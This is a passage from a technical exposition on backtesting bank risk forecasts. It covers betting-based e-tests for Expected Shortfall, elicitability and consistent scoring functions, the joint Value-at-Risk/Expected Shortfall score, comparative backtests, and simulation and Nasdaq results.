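Wang and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2, 5 and 10, which would sort banks into four zones, similar to the three zones based on the Basel exceedance count. They regard 2 as an early warning, since up to half of all adequate forecasters could eventually reach it. Oestmann and Dickhaus explain that actual false alarm rates are usually far below the guaranteed limits, because the limits must hold even for worst-case distributions that rarely arise in practice. They therefore also consider lower thresholds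 than the guarantee requires. A supervisor who lowers the threshold for this reason detects underestimation sooner, but relies on a judgement about which distributions are realistic.

Oestmann and Dickhaus also ask how many days the test needs when VaR is right and the forecast gap between ES and VaR is too small. They simplify the problem by treating each day as a yes-or-no event. Replacing every excess by its average can only increase the expected logarithmic growth of wealth, so the calculation gives an approximate lower bound on the time required. Applied to the bank with a 97.5% VaR of £2 million and an ES forecast of £2.5 million, and assuming the best constant stake, this reasoning gives:

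| True ES (£ million) | ES forecast too low by | Days to 2 | Days to 5 | Days to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.625 | 5% | 1,170 | 2,720 | 3,890 |
| 2.75 | 9% | 380 | 880 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 17% | 140 | 330 | 470 |
| 3.5 | 29% | 60 | 150 | 210 |

Even under these favourable assumptions, wealth takes about five years to reach 10 if the error is 9%. A real test takes longer on average, because the sizes of the excesses vary and the supervisor has to learn what stake to use, though luck can make an individual test faster or slower. Wealth grows faster when VaR is wrong too. When Oestmann and Dickhaus simulate normal losses and set both the 99% VaR and the ES half a standard deviation too low, wealth reaches 20 within 1,000 days in 95% of the runs.

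Researchers have also proposed ways to extend the Basel count of VaR exceedances to ES. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests ES indirectly by counting exceedances at several VaR levels at once. It also describes a traffic-light system for ES that Nick Costanzino and Mike Curran modeled on Basel's. *Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures* (Jiao, Wang and Zhao, 2025) instead extends the betting approach to other risk measures and to comparisons between a bank's forecasts and a regulator's standard model.

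## Elicitability and the comparison of forecasts by scores

A supervisor who compares a bank's risk forecasts with those of a standard model has to decide which are better, even if both are wrong. The usual method is to give each forecast a penalty, called a score, and prefer the forecaster with the lower average score.

The winner can depend on the choice of penalty. Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, repeats a simulation by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting in which three people forecast a volatile price. A statistician reports the conditional mean each day, an optimist always reports 5 and a pessimist always reports 0.05. Their average penalties are:

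| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 3.75 | 0.95 | 19,796 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 20.66 | 4.31 | 93,820 | 0.86 |
| Pessimist | 5.31 | 0.94 | 939 | 18.77 |

Each of the three forecasters scores best under at least one penalty. The average squared error is smallest for someone who reports the mean, while the average absolute error is smallest for someone who reports the median. Before comparing forecasters, we therefore have to say which figure they should report and choose a penalty whose average is smallest when they report it.

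### Scores for Value at Risk

A scoring function $S(x,y)$ is strictly consistent for a risk measure $\mathfrak{s}$ on a class of distributions if, for every distribution $F$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_F\,S(\mathfrak{s}(F),Y) < \mathbb{E}_F\,S(x,Y) \quad\text{for every } x \ne \mathfrak{s}(F).$$

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a risk measure if only the measure's true value minimizes the expected score, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score has to report that value. If other forecasts can tie with the true value, the function is only consistent. A risk measure is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Kent Osband studied such measures in his 1985 thesis, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008.

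The standard score for VaR at level $\beta$ is the pinball score,

$$S(x,y) = (\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}-\beta)(x-y).$$

For 95% VaR, every pound by which the loss exceeds the forecast costs 95p, and every pound by which it falls short of the forecast costs 5p. Suppose we raise the forecast $x$ slightly. With probability $F(x)$ the loss is below the forecast and the penalty rises at rate $1-\beta$. Otherwise the penalty falls at rate $\beta$. The derivative of the expected score is therefore

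$$(1-\beta)F(x) - \beta\,(1-F(x)) = F(x)-\beta.$$

The derivative of the expected score is negative below the quantile and positive above it, so the expected score is smallest at the true VaR. The derivative of the score itself is $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}-\beta$, except at the kink where $x=y$. This derivative is the identification function for VaR, the daily error that Davis adds up in his calibration criterion.

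The small discrete distribution used earlier has a 95% VaR of 3. Its expected pinball score is 0.3315 for a forecast of 2 and 0.2815 for a forecast of either 3 or 4. The last two forecasts tie because the loss is never between 3 and 4. The pinball score is therefore strictly consistent only for distributions with a unique quantile.

Expected Shortfall (ES) equals the smallest expected score divided by $1-\beta$, plus the mean loss. In the example, this is 0.2815 / 0.05 + 0.77 = 6.4. Applying the same operation to a single day's score gives the quantity used in the ridge backtest. ES is thus the smallest expected value of a score for VaR, just as the variance is the smallest expected squared error.

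### From identification functions back to scores

We can also start with an identification function $V$ and integrate it to obtain a score. The expected value of $V$ must be negative for forecasts that are too low and positive for those that are too high, so that the integral falls until the true figure and rises after it. Multiplying $V$ by a positive weight $w$ that depends only on the forecast preserves these signs, so a single identification function yields many scores:

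$$S(x,y)=\int_{x_0}^{x} w(r)\,V(r,y)\,dr+\kappa(y).$$

The term $\kappa(y)$ depends only on the loss, so it does not affect comparisons. For VaR, the formula gives $(\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}-\beta)(G(x)-G(y))$, where $G$ is an increasing function with derivative $w$. The pinball score is the case $G(x)=x$.

Osband's principle states that, for smooth scores and a rich enough class of distributions, the derivative of every strictly consistent score with respect to the forecast $x$ is $w(x)$ times $V$. For every distribution for which $x$ is the right forecast, the expected score has its minimum at $x$, so the derivative of the score has expected value zero there, as does $V$. Since expected values are linear in the probabilities, both functions can have expected value zero for all these distributions only if one is a multiple of the other. The multiple can change with $x$, which gives the weight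 $w(x)$.

Osband also found that an elicitable measure must have convex level sets. This means that if two distributions have the same risk figure, every mixture of them has that figure too. Steinwart, Pasin, Williamson and Zhang proved a converse in 2014, which Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, restate. Under the following conditions, a measure is elicitable if and only if it has an identification function, and if and only if it has convex level sets:

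- The class contains all distributions with bounded densities, or all those whose densities are also bounded away from zero.
- The measure is continuous, so that a small change in the probabilities cannot change the figure abruptly.
- Near every distribution in the interior of the class there are others with a higher figure and others with a lower one.

Without the continuity condition, convex level sets do not guarantee elicitability. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) mentions that the mode, the most likely value, has convex level sets but is not elicitable. The mode is not continuous, because a narrow spike with almost no probability can move it anywhere. The mean is not continuous either if losses have no upper limit, since a tiny probability of an enormous loss can change it by any amount. The theorem then does not apply, but the mean is still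 elicitable because we can write down a score for it directly.

### Why Expected Shortfall has no score of its own

ES does not have convex level sets. At level 0.5, ES is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Compare a certain loss of 2 with a loss of 0, 1 or 3 that has probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both have an ES of 2. If a coin toss decides which of the two applies, the probabilities are:

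| Loss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss | – | – | 1 | – |
| Uncertain loss | 1/2 | 1/4 | – | 1/4 |
| Equal mixture | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The worst half of the mixture consists of a loss of 3, with probability 1/8, and a loss of 2 for the remaining 3/8. The mixture's ES is therefore (3 × 1/8 + 2 × 3/8) / (1/2) = 2.25.

Suppose some score were strictly consistent for ES. A forecast of 2 would then have the lowest expected score under both original distributions. The expected score under the mixture is the average of the expected scores under those two, so 2 would also have the lowest expected score under the mixture. But the mixture's ES is 2.25, so no such score exists on a class that contains all three distributions.

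The ES changes because the two distributions have different VaRs, 2 and 0, so the worst half of the mixture is not an equal blend of their worst halves. If two distributions share both VaR and ES, and their quantiles are unique, their mixture has the same VaR and ES. A score for VaR and ES together may therefore still exist.

The same problem affects most measures that reweight probabilities to emphasise bad outcomes. Noarov and Roth cite results that, among these "distortion" risk measures, essentially only the mean and the quantiles have convex level sets. One alternative is the expectile, which generalises the mean in the way that a quantile generalises the median. At level $\tau$ it is the figure $x$ for which

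$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}(Y-x)^+ = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^+.$$

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, describe expectiles as the only risk measures that are both elicitable and coherent. Coherence implies, among other things, that the risk of combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. But an expectile is harder to interpret than VaR or ES. For normal losses, the expectile that equals the 99% VaR has a level of 0.99855.

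### Calibration within groups of forecasts

Noarov and Roth connect convex level sets to the kind of calibration used for weather forecasts. To check calibration, they group all cases with the same forecast and compare that forecast with the risk measure's value for the pooled outcomes. They call a risk measure "sensible for calibration" if a forecaster who always reports its true value passes this check however the data are generated.

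Pooling cases creates a mixture of their distributions. If half of all days have the certain loss of 2 and half have the uncertain loss, a perfect ES forecaster reports 2 every day. The pooled losses have an ES of 2.25, so the check marks her correct forecasts as wrong. A measure therefore needs convex level sets to be sensible for calibration, and Noarov and Roth prove that this condition is also sufficient for continuous measures. Under the conditions of Steinwart and his co-authors, the measures that are sensible for calibration are exactly the elicitable ones.

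Multicalibration requires the check to succeed within several groups as well, such as days after a market fall and days after a rise. Noarov and Roth give a procedure that achieves it approximately:

1. Find a group and a forecast value for which the average of the identification function is far from zero.
2. For the cases in that group with that forecast, replace the forecast by the value that brings the average closest to zero.
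3. Repeat until no large discrepancy remains.

The identification function is the derivative of a score, so every correction lowers the average score. Since the average cannot fall below that of a perfect forecaster, the corrections must eventually stop. The proof assumes that the expected identification function rises steadily with the forecast, but not too steeply.

The procedure works for ES only jointly with VaR, by correcting the two forecasts in turn. Later work builds on the same link. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) replaces group membership with more general functions of the data, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) studies how much data multicalibration needs for elicitable measures other than the mean.

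### The dispute over backtesting Expected Shortfall

Weber (2006) and Gneiting (2011) showed that ES is not elicitable. This became a practical concern when the Basel Committee proposed basing capital requirements on ES. In *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, Kou and Peng (2014) argued that ES cannot be backtested by comparing forecast errors, because no function can define the error. Their argument concerned only this approach, which they said requires a benchmark model, but according to *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, some authors doubted whether ES could be backtested at all.

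The broader doubt rests on a confusion between testing one forecaster and ranking two. A traditional backtest checks whether a bank's forecasts are correct. It needs a statistic whose distribution is known, at least approximately, when the forecasts are correct, but it does not need a score. Acerbi and Szekely made this point in 2014, as did Davis, and Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) agree in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*. McNeil and Frey had already published a test of ES in 2000.

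In *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) partly answered the claim that ES forecasts cannot be compared by scores. Once VaR is fixed, ES is the mean of the losses beyond it, and the mean is elicitable. They therefore called ES "conditionally elicitable" and suggested handling VaR and ES in separate steps. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) answered the claim fully in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, where they proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions.

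### The joint score

For a VaR forecast $z$, an ES forecast $r$ and a loss $y$, the main part of Fissler and Ziegel's score is, apart from a constant factor,

$$S(z,r,y)=g(r)+g'(r)\,(R-r), \qquad R=z+\frac{(y-z)^+}{1-\beta},$$

where $R$ is the quantity from the ridge backtest and $g$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave. We may also add any consistent score for VaR alone. The formula has a simple geometric meaning. Draw the curve $g$ and its tangent at the ES forecast $r$. The score is the height of that tangent at $R$.

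The expected score is the height of the tangent at the expected value of $R$. The tangent slopes upwards, so the expected score is lowest when that expected value is as small as possible. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's result, this happens when $z$ is the true VaR, and the expected value of $R$ is then the true ES. A strictly concave curve lies below all its tangents except where they touch it, so the lowest tangent at the true ES is the one drawn there. The best forecast $r$ is therefore the true ES.

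If $g$ is the logarithm and ES forecasts are positive, the score is

$$S(z,r,y)=\frac{R}{r}+\log r-1.$$

If the VaR forecast is correct, reporting half the true ES raises the expected score by 0.31, and reporting twice the true ES raises it by 0.19. These increases depend only on the ratio of the forecast to the true ES, so they are the same for every distribution and currency. The score therefore penalises overstating ES, whereas a bank can always pass the e-value test by reporting a high enough ES.

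It also detects the misreport that Acerbi and Szekely's $Z_2$ missed. For standard normal losses at the 95% level, a bank that reports a VaR of 1.8 and an ES of 1.81 has an expected score of 0.746, compared with 0.724 for a bank that reports the true figures.

However, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that joint elicitability allows only joint estimates of VaR and ES to be compared. A bank with a lower average score than its rival may still have worse ES forecasts if its VaR forecasts are sufficiently better. The ES forecasts can be compared on their own if both banks use the same VaR forecasts.

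### Scores and additional information

Two forecasters with different information can issue different figures and both be right. Holzmann and Eulert call a forecast ideal if it is the correct figure for the loss distribution given the forecaster's information. Suppose Anna has all of Ben's information and more, and both issue ideal forecasts. Holzmann and Eulert prove that Anna's expected score is lower than Ben's under any strictly consistent score, unless their forecasts always agree.

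Given everything Anna knows, her forecast has the lowest possible expected score. Ben's forecast is also a number she could have reported, so its score cannot be lower on average.

For VaR, the improvement has a financial meaning because the smallest expected pinball score is essentially ES. Holzmann and Eulert simulate returns with changing volatility and compare a forecaster who tracks volatility with one who always reports the long-run quantile. For one-day 99% VaR, the average ES is 2.51 for the forecaster who tracks volatility and 3.63 for the other, a reduction of 31%. At the 95% level, the reduction is 15%. For 99% forecasts over 66 days, about a quarter of a year, it is only 2% and not statistically significant, because today's volatility has little effect on the total loss over such a long period.

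Counting exceedances does not reveal this advantage. Both forecasters have the right exceedance rate in the long run, and Holzmann and Eulert note that more information does not bring the observed rate closer to its target. They add that analysts sometimes still choose between models by how close this rate is to the target.

The theorem assumes that both forecasters use their information correctly. A complex model with more data but badly estimated parameters may well score worse than a simple one.

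### The comparative backtest

To use scores in supervision, Fissler and colleagues compare a bank's internal model with a standard model chosen by the regulator. Let $d_t$ be the internal model's score on day $t$ minus the standard model's. The test statistic, which follows a method that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, is

$$T=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference over $n$ days and $\hat\sigma$ estimates its day-to-day variability, allowing for correlation over time. If the two models are equally good and the differences behave stably enough over time, $T$ is approximately standard normal in a long record.

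A regulator can use either of two null hypotheses:

- $H_0^-$: the internal model forecasts at least as well as the standard model.
- $H_0^+$: the internal model forecasts at most as well as the standard model.

At the 5% level, a value of $T$ above 1.645 rejects $H_0^-$ and puts the bank in a red zone, while a value below −1.645 rejects $H_0^+$ and puts it in a green zone. Anything in between is amber, because the data do not show which model is better. In the Basel exceedance count, by contrast, amber and red reflect different strengths of evidence against a single hypothesis.

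The choice of hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. If a bank passes unless the regulator can reject $H_0^-$, a short or noisy record helps the bank. If the bank passes only when $H_0^+$ is rejected, it has to show that its model is better. Fissler and colleagues compare the second rule to medicine, where a company has to show in clinical trials that a new drug works. They expect this stricter rule to encourage banks to improve their models.

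Comparing forecasts also avoids a weakness of traditional backtests. When a bank's model fails one, the regulator may impose a fallback that would also have failed and may even be worse.

Fissler and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 simulated records of 250 days each. Each day's loss is normal with variance 1 and a mean $\mu_t$ newly drawn from a standard normal distribution. One model uses $\mu_t$. The other ignores it and always reports figures for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the correct loss distribution for someone who does not know $\mu_t$. The 97.5% ES averages 2.34 for the informed model and is always 3.31 for the other.

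If the bank has the informed model, all the tests give similar results. The comparative test of 99% VaR puts the bank in the green zone in 88% of records, and the exceedance count does so in 89%. The comparative test of VaR and ES together at the 97.5% level puts it there in 87%.

If the bank uses the uninformed model instead, the exceedance count still puts it in the green zone about 89% of the time, because its exceedances are independent and occur at the right rate. Swapping the models reverses the sign of $T$, so the comparative test of VaR puts the bank in the red zone in about 88% of records.

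These two models differ a great deal, and smaller errors take much longer to detect. Suppose losses are independent and standard normal, the standard model is exactly right, and a bank reports the correct 95% VaR but an ES that is 10% too low. With the logarithmic joint score, the average daily difference is 0.0058 and its standard deviation is 0.13. The expected value of $T$ reaches 1.645 after about 1,440 days, or nearly six years, and the bank still has roughly a 50% chance of avoiding the red zone at that point.

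### Nolde and Ziegel's simulation

Nolde and Ziegel examine how traditional tests and scores rate a range of realistic methods. They simulate losses whose mean depends on the previous loss and whose volatility depends on past shocks (an AR-GARCH process). The shocks follow a skewed, heavy-tailed $t$ distribution. Nine methods refit a model of the right general form to the last 500 losses each day and issue 5,000 forecasts. They differ in two respects:

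- When fitting the model, they assume normal, Student $t$ or skewed $t$ shocks. Only the last is correct.
- They then take the tail from the assumed distribution itself, from the model's past residuals, or from a curve fitted to the 60 largest residuals using extreme-value theory.

A tenth forecaster knows the true process. The results for 99% VaR with the pinball score, which Nolde and Ziegel rescale for readability, are:

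| Assumed shocks | Source of the tail | Exceedances | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True process | True process | 0.9% | 1.661 | 1 |
| Skewed $t$ | Fitted curve | 0.9% | 1.693 | 2 |
| Skewed $t$ | Assumed distribution | 0.9% | 1.699 | 3 |
| Student $t$ | Fitted curve | 1.0% | 1.706 | 4 |
| Normal | Fitted curve | 1.0% | 1.712 | 5 |
| Skewed $t$ | Residuals | 1.1% | 1.734 | 6 |
| Student $t$ | Residuals | 1.1% | 1.739 | 7 |
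| Normal | Residuals | 1.1% | 1.740 | 8 |
| Student $t$ | Assumed distribution | 1.8% | 1.761 | 9 |
| Normal | Assumed distribution | 2.5% | 1.865 | 10 |

The two methods whose exceedance rates match the 1.0% target assume the wrong distribution for the shocks and rank only fourth and fifth. The forecaster who knows the true process has an exceedance rate of 0.9%, but she performs significantly better than both in the comparative test. Choosing the method with the exceedance rate closest to 1% would therefore have been a mistake.

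The ranking depends on more than the distribution assumed for the shocks. The skewed $t$ model with residuals ranks below two methods that assume the wrong distribution. Its estimate is noisy because only about five of the 500 residuals lie beyond the 99% quantile, whereas a fitted curve uses 60 residuals.

Nolde and Ziegel also run traditional tests. A test of the exceedance rate alone rejects only the two methods at the bottom of the table. A more demanding test checks conditional calibration, which requires the identification function to have mean zero given everything known when the forecast was made. The assessor multiplies each day's error by quantities known the evening before, such as the VaR forecast itself, and tests whether the products average zero. This can detect forecasts that are too low on dangerous days and too high on quiet ones. The test also rejects the three methods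 based on residuals, but both methods with the 1.0% exceedance rate pass.

A joint score can penalize a model for overestimating ES even when a one-sided test does not reject it. At the 97.5% level, the Student $t$ model that takes its tail from the assumed distribution has an average ES forecast of 1.78, compared with 1.30 under the true process. A test for underestimation alone gives this model a p-value of 1.00, but the joint score ranks it ninth of ten.

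Rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 forecasts, about four years of daily data. Nolde and Ziegel warn that with 250 forecasts, an unrepresentative sample can greatly distort both kinds of backtest.

### Results for the Nasdaq

Nolde and Ziegel apply six of the methods to the Nasdaq Composite index from February 1971 to May 2016, which gives 10,920 forecasts. The table shows exceedances of 99% VaR, the p-value for a test of their rate, the pinball score for 99% VaR, and the logarithmic joint score for VaR and ES at 97.5%.

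| Assumed shocks | Source of the tail | Exceedances | p-value | VaR score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Assumed distribution | 2.3% | below 0.001 | 3.850 | 1.049 |
| Normal | Residuals | 1.3% | 0.017 | 3.584 | 0.964 |
| Normal | Fitted curve | 1.2% | 0.112 | 3.568 | 0.961 |
| Skewed $t$ | Assumed distribution | 1.3% | 0.004 | 3.598 | 0.969 |
| Skewed $t$ | Residuals | 1.2% | 0.046 | 3.590 | 0.962 |
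| Skewed $t$ | Fitted curve | 1.1% | 0.181 | 3.565 | 0.960 |

For VaR, the two kinds of backtest largely agree. Only the methods with fitted curves pass the exceedance rate test at the 5% level, and they also have the best scores. The normal model with its own tail is significantly worse than every other method.

A method can fail a calibration test for VaR and ES together and still have the best score among those compared. A conditional calibration test that accounts for the day's volatility rejects all three methods that assume normal shocks. Yet one of them, the normal model with a fitted curve, has the second-best joint score, and the best under another version of that score. Nolde and Ziegel suggest that the test result depends mainly on the distribution used to fit the model, while the scores depend more on how the tail is treated.

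### Which score to use

Any increasing function $G$ gives a consistent score for VaR, and any suitable $g$ gives one for the pair of VaR and expected shortfall. If one forecaster is ideal and has all the other's information, she does better in expectation under every such score. When both make mistakes, which of them does better can depend on the score used.

Suppose losses are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is ten times larger on rough days than on calm ones, with equally many days of each kind. One forecaster's 99% VaR is 50% too low on calm days, and another's is 30% too low on rough days. Both are right the rest of the time. Under the pinball score, the 30% error adds about two and a half times as much to the expected penalty as the 50% error, because it is larger in pounds. If we use $G(x)=\log x$, the score depends on percentage errors, and the 50% error adds about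 five times as much as the 30% error.

The choice of consistent score would not matter if one forecaster won under all of them, but Nolde and Ziegel report that this almost never happened in the data examples of an earlier study. For ES they recommend the logarithmic joint score. Its comparisons do not depend on the currency unit, and it remains usable with heavier tails than the other scores of this kind that they consider. A regulator would have to announce the score in advance, since otherwise either side could pick the one that favoured it.

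*Discussion of "Elicitability and backtesting"* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) compares pairs of methods with Diebold–Mariano tests instead of ranking them by average score, because average scores may differ only by chance. It also tries scores that assess the forecast of the whole upper tail, not just one risk figure. At levels up to 95%, these scores distinguish better between competing methods. A supervisor could use these scores only if the bank disclosed its predicted tail.

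Nolde and Ziegel propose that the Basel Committee use both kinds of backtest. A bank's model would first have to pass a calibration test, and the regulator would then compare its forecasts with those of a standard model. They worry that a calibration test alone encourages banks to seek the lowest capital requirement that passes instead of the most accurate forecast. The Committee's standardised approach to capital cannot serve as the standard model because it does not produce forecasts of VaR or ES. The regulator would need its own forecasting model, and Nolde and Ziegel suggest one that combines changing volatility, skewed $t$ shocks and past residuals.

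## What each approach assumes about how losses arise

Davis finds it unclear how to apply the definition of elicitability, which concerns one distribution, to a series of losses whose conditional distribution changes every day. He also objects that the expected score violates the weak prequential principle. Burzoni and colleagues attribute a broader criticism to him, that elicitability assumes the loss distribution is known and constant. If score comparisons worked only under that assumption, banks could not use them.

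### The "known distribution" objection

Elicitability does not require anyone to know the loss distribution. A strictly consistent score gives the true figure the best expected score under every distribution in a class, so whoever chooses the score needs to know only that the true distribution belongs to that class. The pinball score for 95% VaR is the same formula whether losses are normal or heavy-tailed. The class can be very large. For the general VaR score, which uses an increasing function $G$, the quantile must be unique and $G(Y)$ must have a finite mean. Davis points out that the second condition always holds if $G$ is bounded.

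The distribution can also change from day to day. Let $q_k$ be the correct VaR for day $k$, and let $x_k$ be any other forecast that someone could have made from the same information. Applying the definition to that day's conditional distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(q_k,Y_k)\mid\mathcal{G}_{k-1}\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[S(x_k,Y_k)\mid\mathcal{G}_{k-1}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{k-1}$ stands for everything known the evening before. If this holds on a calm Monday and on a chaotic Tuesday, it also holds for the two days together. Nolde and Ziegel set up their comparative backtest in this way. They require every conditional distribution to belong to the class, but it can be a different member each day. Davis takes the same step when he adds up identification functions to form a martingale.

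Davis's definition of calibration also covers every process in a class, so if covering a whole class required knowing which process was true, the objection would apply equally to calibration.

Davis is right that the expected score violates the weak prequential principle, because calculating it requires the conditional distribution, which nobody observes. But a comparative backtest uses the average realised score, which depends only on the forecasts and the losses. Calibration likewise replaces an expected error of zero with an average of observed errors.

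### What the average score shows under any process

Realised scores are useful only if their average stays close to the average of the expected scores. For VaR, this requires few assumptions about how losses arise. Suppose two forecasters report different 95% VaRs for the same day. The lower forecast has the better pinball score by 5p per pound of the gap between them if the loss is below both figures, and the worse score by 95p per pound if the loss is above both. If the loss falls between the two figures, the difference is between these extremes. So the difference in scores is never larger than the gap between the forecasts, however large the loss.

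Each day's difference in scores has an expected value given the information from the evening before. The running sum of the deviations from these expected values is a martingale. If the gap between the forecasts never exceeds some fixed amount, the martingale's steps are bounded, and the sum divided by the number of days tends to zero with probability one. Together with the inequality above, this means that a forecaster who always reports the correct VaR has, in the long run, an average score no higher than that of any rival with the same information or less. This holds however volatility changes, and the losses need not have a finite mean.

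For VaR, the long-run result for scores assumes less about the loss distribution than the calibration result, Theorem 5.2, because it does not need continuous distributions. In the earlier discrete example, a forecaster who always reports the correct 97% VaR has an average calibration error that does not approach zero, but no other forecaster can achieve a better expected score.

It applies only when one of the forecasters is right. When both are wrong, the lead can keep switching between them forever. Suppose A is better by 1 point on the first day, B by 1 point a day for the next two days, A for the next four, and B for the next eight, with each phase twice as long as the last. At the ends of the phases, the average difference approaches one third of a point, alternately in A's favour and in B's. Nolde and Ziegel allow for such cases, in which they accept that the two methods have no ranking.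 They add that the problem never arises in a finite record, since its average always has a definite sign. But if the average never settles, we can infer little about the long run from a ranking based on that record.

### Stationarity and mixing

To decide whether a difference in average scores could be due to chance, one needs to know how much the average varies. Diebold and Mariano's test assumes that the series of score differences $d_t$ is stationary. Its mean $\delta$ is then the same every day, and the covariance between two days depends only on how far apart they are. Under suitable further conditions, the average difference over $n$ days is approximately normal with mean $\delta$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$, where

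$$\sigma^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j\ge1}\gamma_j$$

and $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between days $j$ apart. The null hypothesis of equal accuracy is $\delta=0$.

This assumption concerns the score differences, so it can hold even when losses are not stationary. If volatility keeps rising but both forecasters track it equally well, the differences may be stable under a score that measures errors relative to volatility but not under the pinball score.

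Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's 2006 tests replace the assumption of stationarity with mixing, which means roughly that events far apart in time are almost independent. The mean difference may then change over time. According to *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), the approach also restricts forecasters to a fixed window of past data. A bank that refits its model to the last 500 days meets this restriction, but one that uses all its past data does not. A bank that replaces its model halfway through the year is also hard to fit into the scheme, although the weak prequential principle would let an assessor judge its record.

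Both tests also require score differences whose tails are not too heavy. For VaR, this is a mild condition because of the bound above. With the logarithmic joint score for VaR and ES, however, the difference grows in proportion to the loss whenever the two ES forecasts differ. The difference then has finite variance only if the tail losses do, which for a power-law tail requires an index above 2. Davis's estimate of 2.35 for falls in the FTSE 100 only just meets this condition, and with such a tail, a single extreme loss can dominate the estimate of $\sigma^2$.

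Davis himself compares average scores for two series of 90% quantile forecasts of weekly FTSE 100 returns, one from his own algorithm and one designed to carry almost no information. He averages the scores over 1,000 moving windows of 500 weeks, and his algorithm does consistently better. He acknowledges that the comparison has no rigorous justification without mixing or similar assumptions, but finds it effective. The windows overlap heavily and cover only about 1,500 weeks in total, enough for three separate windows, so they provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate windows would.

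In her discussion of Nolde and Ziegel's 2017 paper in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, Marie Kratz (2017) raises the stationarity of score differences as an important practical issue. This matters to banks because a trading desk's positions and the market's volatility both change, and a model that does well in one period may do badly in the next.

### A calm period and a crisis

Suppose a record contains 900 calm days and 100 crisis days, with losses 20 times larger on crisis days. Forecaster A's score is better than B's by 0.01 on each calm day and worse by 0.2 on each crisis day. The assessor can add up these differences, or first divide each one by the typical size of losses at the time, counted as 1 on calm days and 20 on crisis days.

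| Period | Days | A's lead per day, raw | Total | A's lead per day, scaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 900 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Crisis | 100 | −0.2 | −20 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Whole record | 1,000 | −0.011 | −11 | 0.008 | 8 |

B has the better raw score and A has the better scaled score. Both results are correct. The raw score gives a crisis day 20 times the weight of a calm day with the same relative error, which suits a bank worried about how much money it could lose. The scaled score weights all days equally, which may suit someone choosing a method for portfolios of different sizes.

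The scale has to be known the evening before, for example from a volatility forecast. Dividing by the loss that occurred would change which forecast has the lowest expected score. Nolde and Ziegel's logarithmic scores have a similar effect without a separate volatility forecast, because multiplying the forecasts and the losses by 20 leaves the score differences unchanged. Nolde and Ziegel cite research by Andrew Patton and Kevin Sheppard on volatility forecasts, in which such scores gave Diebold–Mariano tests the best overall power.

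The winner on raw scores also depends on the share of crisis days in the record. A wins if that share is below about 4.8%, and B wins if it is above. If losses were stationary, the expected share would be stable and a long enough record could reveal it, but a 1,000-day record may contain one crisis or none.

A significance test can hide this. If the daily differences are those in the table and the assessor treats the days as independent, the standard error of the average is 0.002 and the test statistic is 5.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence for B. But suppose all 100 crisis days belong to a single episode. If the record is divided into ten blocks of 100 days, nine favour A and one favours B. The standard error calculated from the block averages is 0.021, and the statistic falls to 0.5. Estimators of $\sigma^2$ that allow for correlation are meant to correct for this, but one that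 includes correlations over only a few days would miss most of the dependence. Mixing guarantees that a long enough record contains many nearly independent episodes, but four years may not be long enough.

### Sequential tests of daily superiority

Betting methods avoid both stationarity and mixing. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, apply them to probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as whether a loss will exceed a fixed amount. If $p$ and $q$ are the two forecasts, their e-value for the hypothesis that $p$ is at least as good as $q$ is

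$$E=1+\lambda\,\frac{S(p,y)-S(q,y)}{c},$$

where $c$ is the largest amount by which $p$ can beat $q$ that day and $\lambda$ is the share of her wealth that the gambler stakes.

For example, suppose a bank's model gives a 2% probability that tomorrow's loss will exceed £5 million, and the regulator's standard model gives 6%. Under squared error, the bank's forecast scores better by 0.0032 if the loss stays below £5 million and worse by 0.0768 if it does not. A gambler who bets against the bank therefore loses her stake on a day without a large loss and wins 24 times her stake on a day with one. The bet is fair when the true probability is 4%, halfway between the two forecasts. If the true probability is lower, the bank's forecast is better and the gambler loses on average. If the standard model is right every day and these forecasts never change, her best stake is about 2% of her wealth each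 day, and her wealth then takes roughly 660 days to grow to 20 times its starting value.

The false alarm guarantee holds for any process and at any stopping time. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, conventional tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis up to 15% of the time when the assessor could stop early. E-values avoid this but have lower power, although in Henzi and Ziegel's case study of rain forecasts, they led to the same conclusions as the conventional tests.

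The null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every single day. Rejecting it shows only that the other forecaster was better on some days. In the crisis example, each forecaster is better on some days, so with enough data an assessor could reject both the hypothesis that A is always at least as good as B and the reverse. Henzi and Ziegel recommend such tests mainly for comparing a new method with an established benchmark, which the new method must beat in at least some situations.

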